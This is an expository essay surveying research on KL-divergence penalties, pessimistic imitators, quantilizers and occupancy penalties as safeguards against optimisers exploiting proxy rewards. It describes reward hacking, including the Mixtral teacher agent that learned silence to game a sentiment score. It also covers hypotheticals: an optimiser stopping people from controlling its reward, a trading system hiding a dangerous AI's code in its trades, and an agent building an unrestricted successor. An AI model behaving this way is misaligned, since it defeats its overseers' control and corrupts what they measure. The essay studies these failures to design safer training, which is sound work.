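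The training objective does little to remove these mistakes. Training a model to predict a person's actions keeps KL(person‖imitator) small. This objective penalises the imitator for giving low probability to actions the person takes, but barely penalises it for giving a little probability to actions the person never takes. Suppose a person never chooses plan E, and the imitator gives E a probability of 0.001 but otherwise copies the person's odds. KL(person‖imitator) is then −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, which is nearly perfect. Since KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, the optimiser at λ = 2 can be 0.62 nats from this imitator and infinitely far from the person.

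Safety requires a guarantee on the KL divergence in the other order, with the learner's distribution first. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies how to learn a policy with this guarantee from a teacher who reveals either a single action or the probabilities of all actions in each situation. Neither kind of teacher gives feedback about situations that never come up in training.

### The theorem on unprecedented events

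The main theorem in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* concerns situations that nobody has visited. Cohen and colleagues consider an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that gives every computable model some weight but favours simple ones. A model whose program is ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The imitator then updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the actions of the person it imitates.

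Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K of something is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A string of a million zeros has a very low K, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record itself.

Some events have never happened but are easy to describe, such as the agent being about to take an action that will probably send an email to the White House.

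1. For every model of the person, write a twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens. From then on, the twin predicts that the person will pursue the optimiser's objective almost perfectly.
2. The twin's program needs extra code to recognise the event, compute the objective and specify how good a result to reach. The extra length is at most Δ = K(event) + K(objective) + K(target) + d bits, where the constant d covers a search routine and some bookkeeping.
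3. Each twin therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of its original. The two make identical predictions before the event, so no amount of data changes this ratio.
4. When the event happens, the twins together hold at least about 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that a near-perfect optimiser gives it.
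5. The log density ratio is then at most Δ ln 2 for every sequence, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

A near-perfect optimiser is thus within about 0.69Δ nats of the imitator for the rest of its run, however careful the person was. The best policy under any budget above that figure scores at least as well as the near-perfect optimiser. The theorem is not directly about harm. Cohen and colleagues also assume that near-maximal scores are dangerous, for instance because the only way to keep the reward at its maximum permanently is to stop people from controlling it.

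The imitator has no data on what the person does after such an event, so it cannot rule out much, even though it has made no error of reasoning. It is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour.

How tight the budget must be depends on Δ. Cohen and colleagues call the constant d small, since it covers a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. But even 100 bytes of code is 800 bits, or about 555 nats, far more than the 10 or 20 nats of a typical short experiment. It is not much, though, for a budget that builds up over an agent's lifetime. At 0.15 nats per token, the target of one system mentioned earlier, the total reaches 555 nats after only 3,700 tokens.

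More training data barely helps. The bound depends on the amount of data only through the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event yet to occur. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. They illustrate this by comparing how hard it is to describe the simplest new event of the past month of your life and the simplest new event of your second month. The arrival of a given time step also counts as an event, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. For example, 10¹⁰⁰ takes a few symbols to write, whereas most numbers of that size take more than 300 bits. The optimiser can also copy the imitator without incurring any KL penalty until a suitable event occurs, and then use its whole KL budget.

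The main weakness of the result is that it relies on Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry about real systems as they get more careful. That seems fair as a warning, but it doesn't show how much probability an actual neural network assigns to such twins.

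### The teacher that fell silent

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, played the student and also served as the baseline for the teacher. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply's sentiment was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as a reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

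Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a weight that worked. Once the agent had found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. So they built a network that enforces a KL budget for the whole episode. At each token, the network outputs a distribution and the amount of the remaining budget to use. The program then mixes that distribution with Mixtral's own so that the divergence matches that amount. Three training runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10 nats, though they discarded one of the four because that agent had learned too little.

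The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many fit into one episode. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it in the first few turns to establish the silence. Mixtral then assigned a higher probability to further silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns. With 10 nats, it could not force the student's replies to be empty, but it used almost all of its budget steering the conversation towards empty replies.

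GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | First is "better" | First is "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

When the team doubled the episode length but kept the total KL budget the same, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The divergence per token fell, but the behaviour was no closer to normal, because more of each transcript came after the switch to empty replies.

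A KL divergence of 10 nats is enough for an agent to produce only a kind of conversation that the baseline produces once in about 22,000 (e¹⁰) attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator while moving more than 10 nats away from the people it imitates. This is a plausible guess, but nobody measured how often silent teachers occur in the training text. If they occur more than once in 22,000 conversations, the agent could have behaved the same way while staying within 10 nats of a perfect imitator.

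The experiment supports the middle step of the argument, that an optimiser can push an imitator into a simple pattern for a small initial KL penalty and then stay there with almost no further penalty. It does not confirm the theorem, because no unprecedented event set off the change and Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator. The result was also bad teaching rather than a catastrophe. In the theorem, the optimiser's policy is simple because "maximise this objective" is a short instruction, whereas silence is simple for a different reason and happens to score well.

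Readers of Cohen and colleagues have compared this to adversarial examples, the slightly altered images that make a classifier fail. In both cases a search maximises some function while staying within a small distance of normal data. One reader suggested checking that an output looks normal at several scales, from single tokens up to a summary of the whole text. A teacher who says nothing for a whole lesson would probably stand out in a summary. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of check as a penalty.

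### A pessimistic imitator

The proposed remedy is a baseline that never gives an action more probability than the person does. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator with this property in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It ranks its models of the person by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the person to act.

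Suppose two models of a person choosing among the five plans are equally credible:

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.054 | 0.05 |
| E | 0 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Ask for help | | | | 0.10 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the two models and gives plan E a probability of 0.001, which is enough for an optimiser to exploit. The pessimistic imitator gives E a probability of zero, because in one credible model the person never chooses it.

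The safety proof takes one line. If the true model of the person is among those kept, the imitator's probability ν(x) is at most the person's probability μ(x) for every action x. Then log[p(x)/ν(x)] is at least log[p(x)/μ(x)], and averaging under p gives

KL(p‖ν) ≥ KL(p‖μ).

Any optimiser within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person, and cannot do anything the person would never do. An ordinary imitator cannot provide this guarantee because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

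The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. A smaller α makes the imitator safer, but it also keeps more models in the set and makes the imitator ask for help more often. In a toy example, the imitator takes over restaurant recommendations from an employee of a travel agency whose clients leave if the recommendations look wrong. There are 531,441 possible models of the employee, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, the chance that the true one ever drops out of the set is at most about one in 190 million. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, or on about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left.

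The general bound on asking for help is far weaker than this result. Under it, the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite, so requests eventually become rare, but with the toy example's numbers the limit on that sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The proof also requires the true model to be among the initial candidates, which is unrealistic for a human. The designer also has to guess w to choose α.

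The pessimistic imitator has further drawbacks as a baseline. When its probabilities add up to S, an optimiser that always acts without help has a divergence of at least −ln S, which is 0.11 nats for the table above but 4.6 nats if the models agree on only 1% of the probability. In a new situation, every policy may exceed the budget, so the optimiser must be free to refuse and hand over to a person, who has to be available. There is also no practical way to compute the imitator for a large language model. An ensemble of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

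A more basic objection is that the method stops working when someone wants the AI to do what the demonstrator couldn't. People can reasonably reward an agent for winning at chess or curing malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps it took. One reply is that where past rewards are a good guide to new situations, past behaviour probably is too. This reply seems weakest for malaria, where success is easy to recognise but nobody knows what normal steps towards it would look like. Cohen and colleagues expect their method to limit superhuman performance, and aim for a system that is decently superhuman without being catastrophic.

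### Later forms of pessimism

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a version that can run on existing models. It needs k models, of which at least s are safe, but it doesn't need to know which ones. In each round, the algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each of the k models gives this output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k. After R rounds without an acceptance, it abstains.

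In any one round, the chance of producing a given output is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign it, which is at most the average over the s safest models. Over R rounds, the risk is therefore at most R times the average risk of those s models, for any definition of harm. With s = 1, the accepted outputs follow the pointwise minimum of the models' distributions, as in the pessimistic imitator. For the two models in the table, each round succeeds 90% of the time, so with two rounds the algorithm abstains only 1% of the time. Long texts are much harder because even harmless language models may spread their probability over such different texts that their overlap shrinks exponentially with length. The algorithm then nearly always abstains, so it suits short, constrained answers better.

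*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model pessimistic instead of the baseline. With an ordinary reward model, the policy did much better with a KL penalty than without one. Once the reward model was trained to score cautiously, the policy did better without the penalty. This suggests that the penalty had mainly been compensating for overestimated rewards. A pessimistic reward model doesn't help with a harm it can't detect.

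*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the penalty and uses the twin argument to make the agent cautious. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior beliefs allow for a reward as low as −L, where L is very large. For any simple event that has never happened, some of its models of the world match all past experience and predict a reward of −L forever once the event occurs. Experience can't rule these models out, for the same reason that it couldn't rule out the twins. An agent used to high rewards could gain little from the event and lose a great deal, so it avoids it. Whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over.

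Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(event) + c), for some constant c, the optimiser never causes the event before a mentor has done so. The mentor only has to know a safe action, not recognise every dangerous one. The optimiser also learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor on all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

The L that the guarantee needs grows quickly with the complexity of the event. An event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L above 10³⁰, even before counting the constant, and the bound on how often the agent hands over to the mentor for safety grows in proportion to L. The agent avoids beneficial novelty as firmly as harmful novelty, so it would refuse a simple, unprecedented success that no mentor could achieve. Like the ideal imitator, it is not computable. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who took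 over from the original agent might be unable to stop that successor.

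## Applying the limit over many steps

Most optimisers act many times, and each action changes the situation in which they choose the next. A designer can limit each action, the whole sequence of actions, or the resulting situations. These limits can allow very different amounts of harm.

### The chain rule

A trajectory is a full record of situations and actions from start to finish. As Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, write it, its probability is a product with two factors per step, one for the action the agent chooses and one for how the environment responds. If the optimiser and the baseline face the same environment, the second kind of factor cancels in the density ratio. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum, and averaging over the optimiser's trajectories gives the chain rule:

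KL(P‖P0) = E_P[Σ KL(p(·|h_t)‖p0(·|h_t))].

Here P and P0 are the distributions over whole trajectories, and h_t is everything that happened before step t. The divergence over the whole trajectory is the expected sum of the divergences at each step.

A KL budget that looks tight for one step can be very loose over a whole task. At 0.05 nats a step, 1,000 steps add up to 50 nats, which lets the optimiser always follow a course of action that the baseline follows once in 5 × 10²¹ attempts.

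Suppose the baseline has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster at each step, or about one in a thousand over 1,000 steps. By the two-group formula, a limit of 0.05 nats per step lets the chance at each step rise to about 0.64%. At that rate, a disaster is 99.8% likely over 1,000 steps. A limit of 0.69 nats for the whole task would keep the chance of disaster below about 16.5%.

The tighter budget reduces the gain the optimiser can achieve. If the proxy costs of the steps are independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation σ, the Gaussian rule gives a total gain of about 316σ at 0.05 nats per step, compared with about 37σ at 0.69 nats for the whole task.

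A penalty of λ per nat adds up to the same expected total whether it is applied at every step or to the whole trajectory, so an optimiser that plans ahead behaves identically in both cases. A budget is different, because setting it for the whole task lets the optimiser save its divergence for the moment when it is most useful, as the silent teacher did in the Mixtral experiment.

### Todorov's control problem

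An optimiser that plans ahead must weigh the divergence at each step against all the later losses it might prevent. This calculation is generally hard, but *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) identifies a class of problems in which it reduces to linear equations.

The system's passive dynamics P(x′|x) give the probability that it moves from state x to state x′ when nobody intervenes, and they are the baseline. The controller replaces them with transition probabilities u(x′|x) that it chooses. The total cost at each step is a state cost q(x) plus KL(u‖P). This sets λ to 1, and for any other λ we can divide the state costs by λ first.

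Let v(x) be the lowest expected total still to pay, starting from x. It satisfies

v(x) = q(x) + min over u of { KL(u‖P) + Σ u(x′)v(x′) }.

The part in braces is the single-step penalised problem again, with v as the cost, so its minimum is the free energy −log Σ P(x′|x) exp(−v(x′)). Now define the desirability of a state as z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is close to 1 where little cost remains and close to 0 where a lot remains. Exponentiating both sides gives

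z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ P(x′|x) z(x′).

This equation is linear in z. The best transitions are the passive ones, reweighted by desirability:

u\*(x′|x) = P(x′|x) z(x′) / Σ P(y|x) z(y),

where the sum runs over all next states y.

#### A three-state example

A cart can be far from a dock, near it, or at it. Left alone, a far cart stays far or moves near with equal probability, and a near cart moves far or reaches the dock with equal probability. Each step away from the dock costs ln 2, about 0.69, so exp(−q) is ½. The task ends at the dock, where z = 1. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, give the equations for tasks that end in this way, and here they are

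z(far) = ½[½ z(far) + ½ z(near)],

z(near) = ½[½ z(far) + ½].

The first gives z(far) = z(near)/3. Substituting this into the second gives z(near) = 3/11, so z(far) = 1/11.

| Position | Desirability z | Lowest expected total v | Passive chance of moving closer | Best chance of moving closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 1/11 | 2.40 | 50% | 75% |
| Near | 3/11 | 1.30 | 50% | 92% |
| Dock | 1 | 0 | | |

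From the far position, the controlled cart docks after 2.55 steps on average instead of 6. The 2.40 in the table consists of 1.76 in state costs and 0.63 nats of divergence. A controller based only on the cost of the next state would not move a far cart closer, because the far and near positions have the same cost.

The solution also agrees with the tilted distribution over whole routes. The direct route, from far to near to dock, has a passive probability of ¼ and a cost of 2 ln 2, so its weight is ¼ × exp(−2 ln 2) = 1/16. Dividing by z(far) gives 11/16, which equals the product of the two controlled probabilities, 3/4 × 11/12. Desirability is the constant Z from the single-step formula, calculated separately for each starting state. We can therefore estimate it by running the system passively many times from that state and averaging exp(−cost).

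#### What the linearity depends on

The equations are linear because the controller sets the transition probabilities directly. Guan, Raginsky and Willett explain in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Kullback–Leibler Control Cost* (2014) that in an ordinary decision problem, the agent picks from a list of actions, each with a fixed distribution over next states. If the cart's motor has only two settings, perhaps neither gives a 75% chance of moving closer, and then the formula for the minimum no longer applies.

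The linear equations make the agent too optimistic when it cannot control chance in the environment. Suppose the baseline chooses equally often between a safe option that costs 2 and a gamble that costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. The gamble's expected cost is 5, so at λ = 1 an agent that can choose only between the options should gamble about 5% of the time. The linear equations assume that the agent can also change the odds of the gamble's outcomes, at a penalty of 1 per nat. This lowers the gamble's effective cost to −ln(½ + ½e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.69, and the agent gambles 79% of the time.

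Bhole and colleagues give the agent's choices and the environment's responses separate KL weights. They classify the case where the two weights are equal, which gives the linear equation again, as risk-seeking. An infinite weight on the environment's responses gives the correct 5%. The issue doesn't arise when a language model writes a single reply, because the next state is just the text so far plus the token the model chose.

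Dvijotham and Todorov derive a risk-averse version that stays linear. They replace the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, and show that the controller then behaves as if an opponent could alter its chosen transitions, subject to a penalty. The risk aversion applies to the measured cost, and can push the controller further from the baseline. With their risk parameter at ½, the cart's chances of moving closer rise from 75% and 92% to 77% and 95%, because a cart that hurries is less likely to accumulate a large cost. If hurrying caused the hidden harm, the risk-averse controller would do more harm.

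#### Costs that change

For a task with no natural end, the controller minimises the average cost per step. *Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (Neu and Gómez, 2017) shows how to find z in this case. Multiplying each row of the passive transition matrix by exp(−q) for that row's state gives a new matrix, and z is the eigenvector for its largest eigenvalue. The lowest average cost is minus the logarithm of that eigenvalue.

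They then let the state costs change arbitrarily from round to round and reveal them only after the controller has acted. The controller uses the policy that would be best for the average of the costs seen so far. Its extra cost over the best fixed policy in hindsight grows only as log² T after T rounds, whereas the bound for the earlier method of Guan and colleagues grew roughly as T^(3/4). This works because, under the KL cost, a small change in the state costs changes the best transitions only slightly. So a designer who keeps correcting the proxy can expect behaviour to change gradually, provided the passive dynamics mix quickly and the controller knows them.

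### Limiting each step or the whole plan

The difference between limiting each step and limiting the whole plan is easier to see with quantilizers, because caps on density ratios multiply. A cap of 8 on each of ten independent decisions lets some combinations become 8¹⁰, or about a billion, times as likely as under the baseline. Keeping the overall cap at 8 for 1,000 decisions would require a cap of about 1.002 on each.

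Jessica Taylor illustrated this with two games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number, and the baseline picks uniformly at random. If q is ⅛, an agent that quantilizes each game separately picks both numbers from between 0.875 and 1. An agent that quantilizes the two games together picks from the pairs whose sum is at least 1.5, which make up one eighth of all pairs.

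| Rule | Average total score | Divergence (nats) | Largest rise in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each game separately, q = ⅛ | 1.875 | 4.16 | 64-fold |
| Both games together, q = ⅛ | 1.667 | 2.08 | 8-fold |
| Each game separately, q = 0.354 | 1.646 | 2.08 | 8-fold |

The 64-fold rise occurs if all the harm comes from pairs in which both numbers are above 0.875. The baseline names such a pair one time in 64, while the agent that treats the games separately always does. Taking a larger fraction in each game, as in the last row, restores the 8-fold limit, but the agent then scores slightly less than it would by quantilizing the pair.

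If the harm of a pair is the sum of the harms of its two numbers, quantilizing each game separately raises expected harm at most 8-fold, because each term rises at most 8-fold. The same argument works for any number of games, so each step could have a generous limit however long the task lasted.

Taylor warned against assuming that harm adds up in this way, because nearly all of it can come from the correlation between actions that are each ordinary on their own. In her example, a trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and the baseline does either with equal probability. Another computer happens to record each trade as a 0 or a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. The system could choose its trades so that the record is the code of a dangerous AI.

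Each trade is at most twice as likely as under the baseline, but the whole sequence is 2^1,000,000 times as likely, and its divergence from the baseline is about 693,000 nats. A designer who assumed that harm adds up across trades would still conclude that expected harm had at most doubled. Quantilizing each trade independently would not by itself produce this sequence. The example is an argument against the designer's assumption, and Taylor left open whether a weaker assumption could permit ordinary step-by-step quantilizing while ruling out hidden codes.

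A small KL limit on each step would hamper the trading system but might not stop it. At 0.05 nats a trade, the system could match the intended bit only about 66% of the time, and a program with a third of its bits wrong would not run. But if the other computer took a majority vote over each block of a hundred trades, it would read nearly every bit correctly, and a million trades would carry 10,000 bits.

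### Quantilal control

Quantilizing whole plans is safe against such correlations but difficult to compute, since the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. Vanessa Kosoy proposes a compromise that applies when harm depends on which states the agent visits. Each state s has an unknown, nonnegative penalty, and the total harm is the sum of the penalties of the visited states, discounted at a constant rate over time. As in Taylor's derivation from the proxy's average error, the designer knows only that the average harm under the baseline is at most k.

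In the worst case, all the harm again lies where the agent exceeds the baseline by the largest factor, so in cost form the agent minimises

E[C] + k × max over s of [d(s)/d0(s)],

where d(s) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s, and d0(s) is the baseline's share. A policy that does this is called quantilal. It is the earlier rule with shares of time in place of action probabilities.

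The environment restricts which shares of time are possible, since an agent cannot spend all its time at the dock without first travelling there. The solution is therefore no longer a sample from a top fraction. As in ordinary planning, there is always a best policy that depends only on the current state, but here it may have to randomise.

Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proves that an algorithm can find such a policy exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. The algorithm solves a linear program, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Its unknowns are the shares of time φ(s, a) that the agent spends taking action a in state s, together with the guaranteed score. The constraints are:

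- The shares are never negative and add up to 1.
- The agent enters each state as often as the environment's transition probabilities imply.
- The agent spends no time in states that the baseline never visits.
- For every state s, the guaranteed score is at most the expected reward minus k × d(s)/d0(s).

Dividing φ(s, a) by the total share for state s then gives the probability of taking action a there.

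The guarantee depends heavily on what counts as a state. If the state of the trading system is only the current market price, the rule cannot limit the hidden program. If the state includes the full record of trades, the rule limits the chance of any particular program, because each record is a state that the baseline reaches with a tiny probability. But a million trades have 2^1,000,000 possible records, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would still be too slow. The algorithm also needs to know the transition probabilities of the environment, which is realistic for a small simulated world but not for most others.

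### Penalising actions or the states they lead to

Most KL penalties in machine learning compare the action probabilities of the policy and the baseline, which are easy to measure because both output them. Kosoy's rule instead compares the states that the two policies visit. Over a long task, the two comparisons can give very different results.

Suppose a controller nudges a reading up or down by one unit every minute, and the baseline does each with equal probability. An optimiser that nudges upwards 55% of the time has a divergence from the baseline of only 0.005 nats at every step. After 100 minutes, its average reading is 10 units higher than the baseline's, which is one standard deviation. After 10,000 minutes, the average is 1,000 units higher, or ten standard deviations, and the baseline has less than one chance in 10²² of being that high at that time.

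By the chain rule, the divergence of the whole trajectory has grown to about 50 nats, so a small limit on the trajectory's total divergence would have prevented the drift. A penalty might not have, because the proxy reward also accumulates. If a higher reading increases the reward at every later step, the total extra reward can exceed the sum of the small penalties, however many there are.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports an example from a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy trained on it gave slightly less insulin than the baseline, and its action probabilities stayed close to the baseline's, but patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

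Their remedy is to penalise the divergence between occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair. This is the same quantity as φ in Kosoy's linear program. For a chatbot that gives one reply to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because the reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The penalties differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

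Occupancy penalties can also miss some harms, because an occupancy measure ignores the order of events. If the program hidden in the trades contains equal numbers of 0s and 1s, the trading system buys and sells exactly as often as the baseline. When the state is only the market price, the occupancy divergence can be close to zero even though the trajectory divergence is 693,000 nats. An occupancy penalty suits harms that come from being in bad states, but a trajectory penalty is safer when the harm might come from the order of events.

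### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues also give a condition under which an occupancy penalty guarantees a good result. They call a proxy reward r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the baseline visits. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the baseline. An r-correlated proxy can be arbitrarily wrong about states and actions the baseline rarely or never visits.

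Let g be the optimiser's gain in proxy reward and G its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the baseline. Their main theorem is

G ≥ [g − √((1 − r²)χ²)]/r,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures, without the factor of ½ used earlier for single choices. To prove it, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the baseline, and consider the proxy minus r times the true reward. This difference has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the baseline. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the optimiser's occupancy measure can change its average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

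The theorem suggests maximising proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ equal to √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the baseline. The penalty can therefore be smaller when the proxy is more accurate. With r = 0.6 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.17, while a proxy gain of 0.7 could still come with a true loss.

The bound cannot always guarantee improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy beats the baseline on both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. Following the bound would then keep the optimiser from doing worse than the baseline, but also from doing better. Action penalties have no comparable guarantee, because for almost any way of measuring and scaling the divergence between action probabilities, there is a problem in which a policy improves the penalised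 objective but lowers the true reward.

The weak point is r, the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward. In the five-plan example, r is about −0.09 because plan E's rare but enormous harm dominates the variance of the true reward, so the theorem does not apply. But a designer whose sample missed plan E would measure a correlation of exactly 1, and the formula would set λ to zero.

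#### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks with exploitable proxies:

- In traffic control, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true objective is short commutes. Without a penalty, the cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move freely.
- In pandemic control, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost.
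- The glucose task is the one described above.
- In the tomato world, a robot waters plants on a small grid, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the plants appear watered.
- In the language-model task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true objective.

This table shows the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

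| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | same as on actions |
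| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as on actions |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not run |

Every penalty prevented the collapse caused by optimising the proxy alone. The choice between penalising actions and penalising occupancy mattered most in the glucose task, where action penalties did no better than the baseline and occupancy penalties achieved most of the possible improvement. In the pandemic task, even occupancy penalties achieved little of the possible improvement. Replacing KL with chi-squared usually mattered less than the choice between actions and occupancy, and the main exception was the tomato world.

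The occupancy rows use shares of state-action pairs. Penalties on states alone did better in the pandemic task, with −10.24 for KL and −10.68 for chi-squared, but were less reliable in the traffic task. The KL version there had a median of −1.34 and a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one run must have done very badly.

These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose each penalty weight by looking at the true reward, which a designer cannot see. They also report that the chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights, which is more useful to a designer who has to guess the weight.

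Occupancy penalties are harder to apply than action penalties because occupancy measures cannot be calculated directly in a large environment. The method, ORPO, trains a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the optimiser's states and actions from the baseline's. The discriminator's confidence is used to estimate the density ratio, so the accuracy of the limit depends on how well the discriminator is trained.

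#### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that ORPO trained the discriminator too little. The resulting policies still visited states and actions that the baseline never did, where the ratio should have been infinite. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced these visits and improved the worst-case results.

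Their main proposal is to choose the policy whose true reward is highest in the worst case, over every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy. They solve the opponent's half of this problem exactly. In the notation above, the worst-case true gain is

rg − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

The term χ² − g² is the part of the divergence that the gain in proxy reward does not account for. With r = 0.6 and χ² = 1, the two guarantees compare as follows:

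| Proxy gain g | Guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Both versions are positive exactly when g exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²), so the same policies are certain to beat the baseline under either one. The exact version gives a larger guarantee to policies that turn nearly all their divergence into proxy reward, so it can rank policies differently.

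In the traffic, pandemic, glucose and language-model tasks, the new method had better worst-case results than ORPO, and its true reward remained competitive. This comparison left out trajectories that reached states or actions the baseline never visits, because the opponent could make the reward there arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues reported the time spent in those states and actions separately. They detected none in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but caution that the discriminator may have missed rare cases.

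A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This restricts the opponent to more plausible rewards, and the worst-case weights show a designer which features the policy neglects. The variant performed best when the assumption held, but it performed worse when the true reward included features absent from training.

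The designer still has to choose r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Unlike the choice of weights for ORPO, this procedure doesn't need the true reward, but it doesn't measure the actual correlation. If the true correlation is lower than the chosen r, the true reward lies outside the set the opponent could choose from, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

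## What language-model training shows

Most measurements of what a KL penalty does in practice come from training language models. Here an action is a whole reply, and the reward comes from a reward model trained on human choices or from an automatic checker.

### How the penalty enters training

Developers start with two copies of a model already trained to imitate good replies. One copy, the reference model, stays frozen and serves as the baseline. The other, the policy, generates replies, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to increase its reward.

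The exact divergence is an average over every possible reply, so the training program has to estimate it from the replies that the policy happens to write. By the chain rule, a reply's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so the program runs each reply through both models and charges λ log(p/p0) at every token. For a whole reply, *ODIN* (2024), a study of models that learn to write too much, gives the adjusted reward as

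score − λ log[p(reply)/p0(reply)].

Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of a short reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, and the reference model gives them 0.25, 0.9 and 0.8. The log ratios are 0.69, 0 and −0.29, which add up to 0.41 nats. At λ = 0.1, the penalty lowers the reply's score by 0.04. The third token raises the score slightly, because the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference model does.

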